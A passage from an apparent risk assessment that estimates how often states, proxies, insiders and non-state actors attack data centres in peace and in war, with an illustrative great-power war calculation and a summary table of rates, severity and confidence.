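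The order is reversed in wartime. States attacked at least eight data centres in 2026, and one attack can lead to others. Ukraine hit the Yandex sites in retaliation for Russian strikes on its own data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Retaliation makes attacks cluster, which is another reason not to treat this year's count as a steady rate.

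States also probably account for most of the risk of level 4, even in years that begin in peace. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a war between the United States and China or Russia has a 1% chance of starting in any year, and that such a war would have a 20% chance of disabling several of the largest campuses for a month. The yearly chance of such damage would then be 0.2%, four times the central estimate for non-state actors.

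| Condition | Rank by rate | Attacker | Attacks a year, worldwide | Typical severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 | Non-state actors | About 2 (range 0.1 to 7) | 1 or 2 | Moderate |
| Peace | 2 | Insiders | About 0.3 (up to 1.5) | Unknown at data centres; long outages at nuclear plants | Low |
| Peace | 3 | Proxies | About 0.1 (up to 1) | Probably 2 | Low |
| Peace | 4 | States | About 0.03 | Probably 3 | Moderate |
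| War | 1 | States | At least 8 in 2026 | 2 or 3; possibly 4 in a war between great powers | High for the wars of 2026, low for a larger one |
| War | 2 | Non-state actors | Probably above the peacetime rate near the fighting | 2, possibly 3 | Low |
| War | 3 | Proxies | Probably above the peacetime rate | 2 | Low |
| War | 4 | Insiders | Unknown, though governments would have more reason to recruit them | Possibly 3 | Very low |
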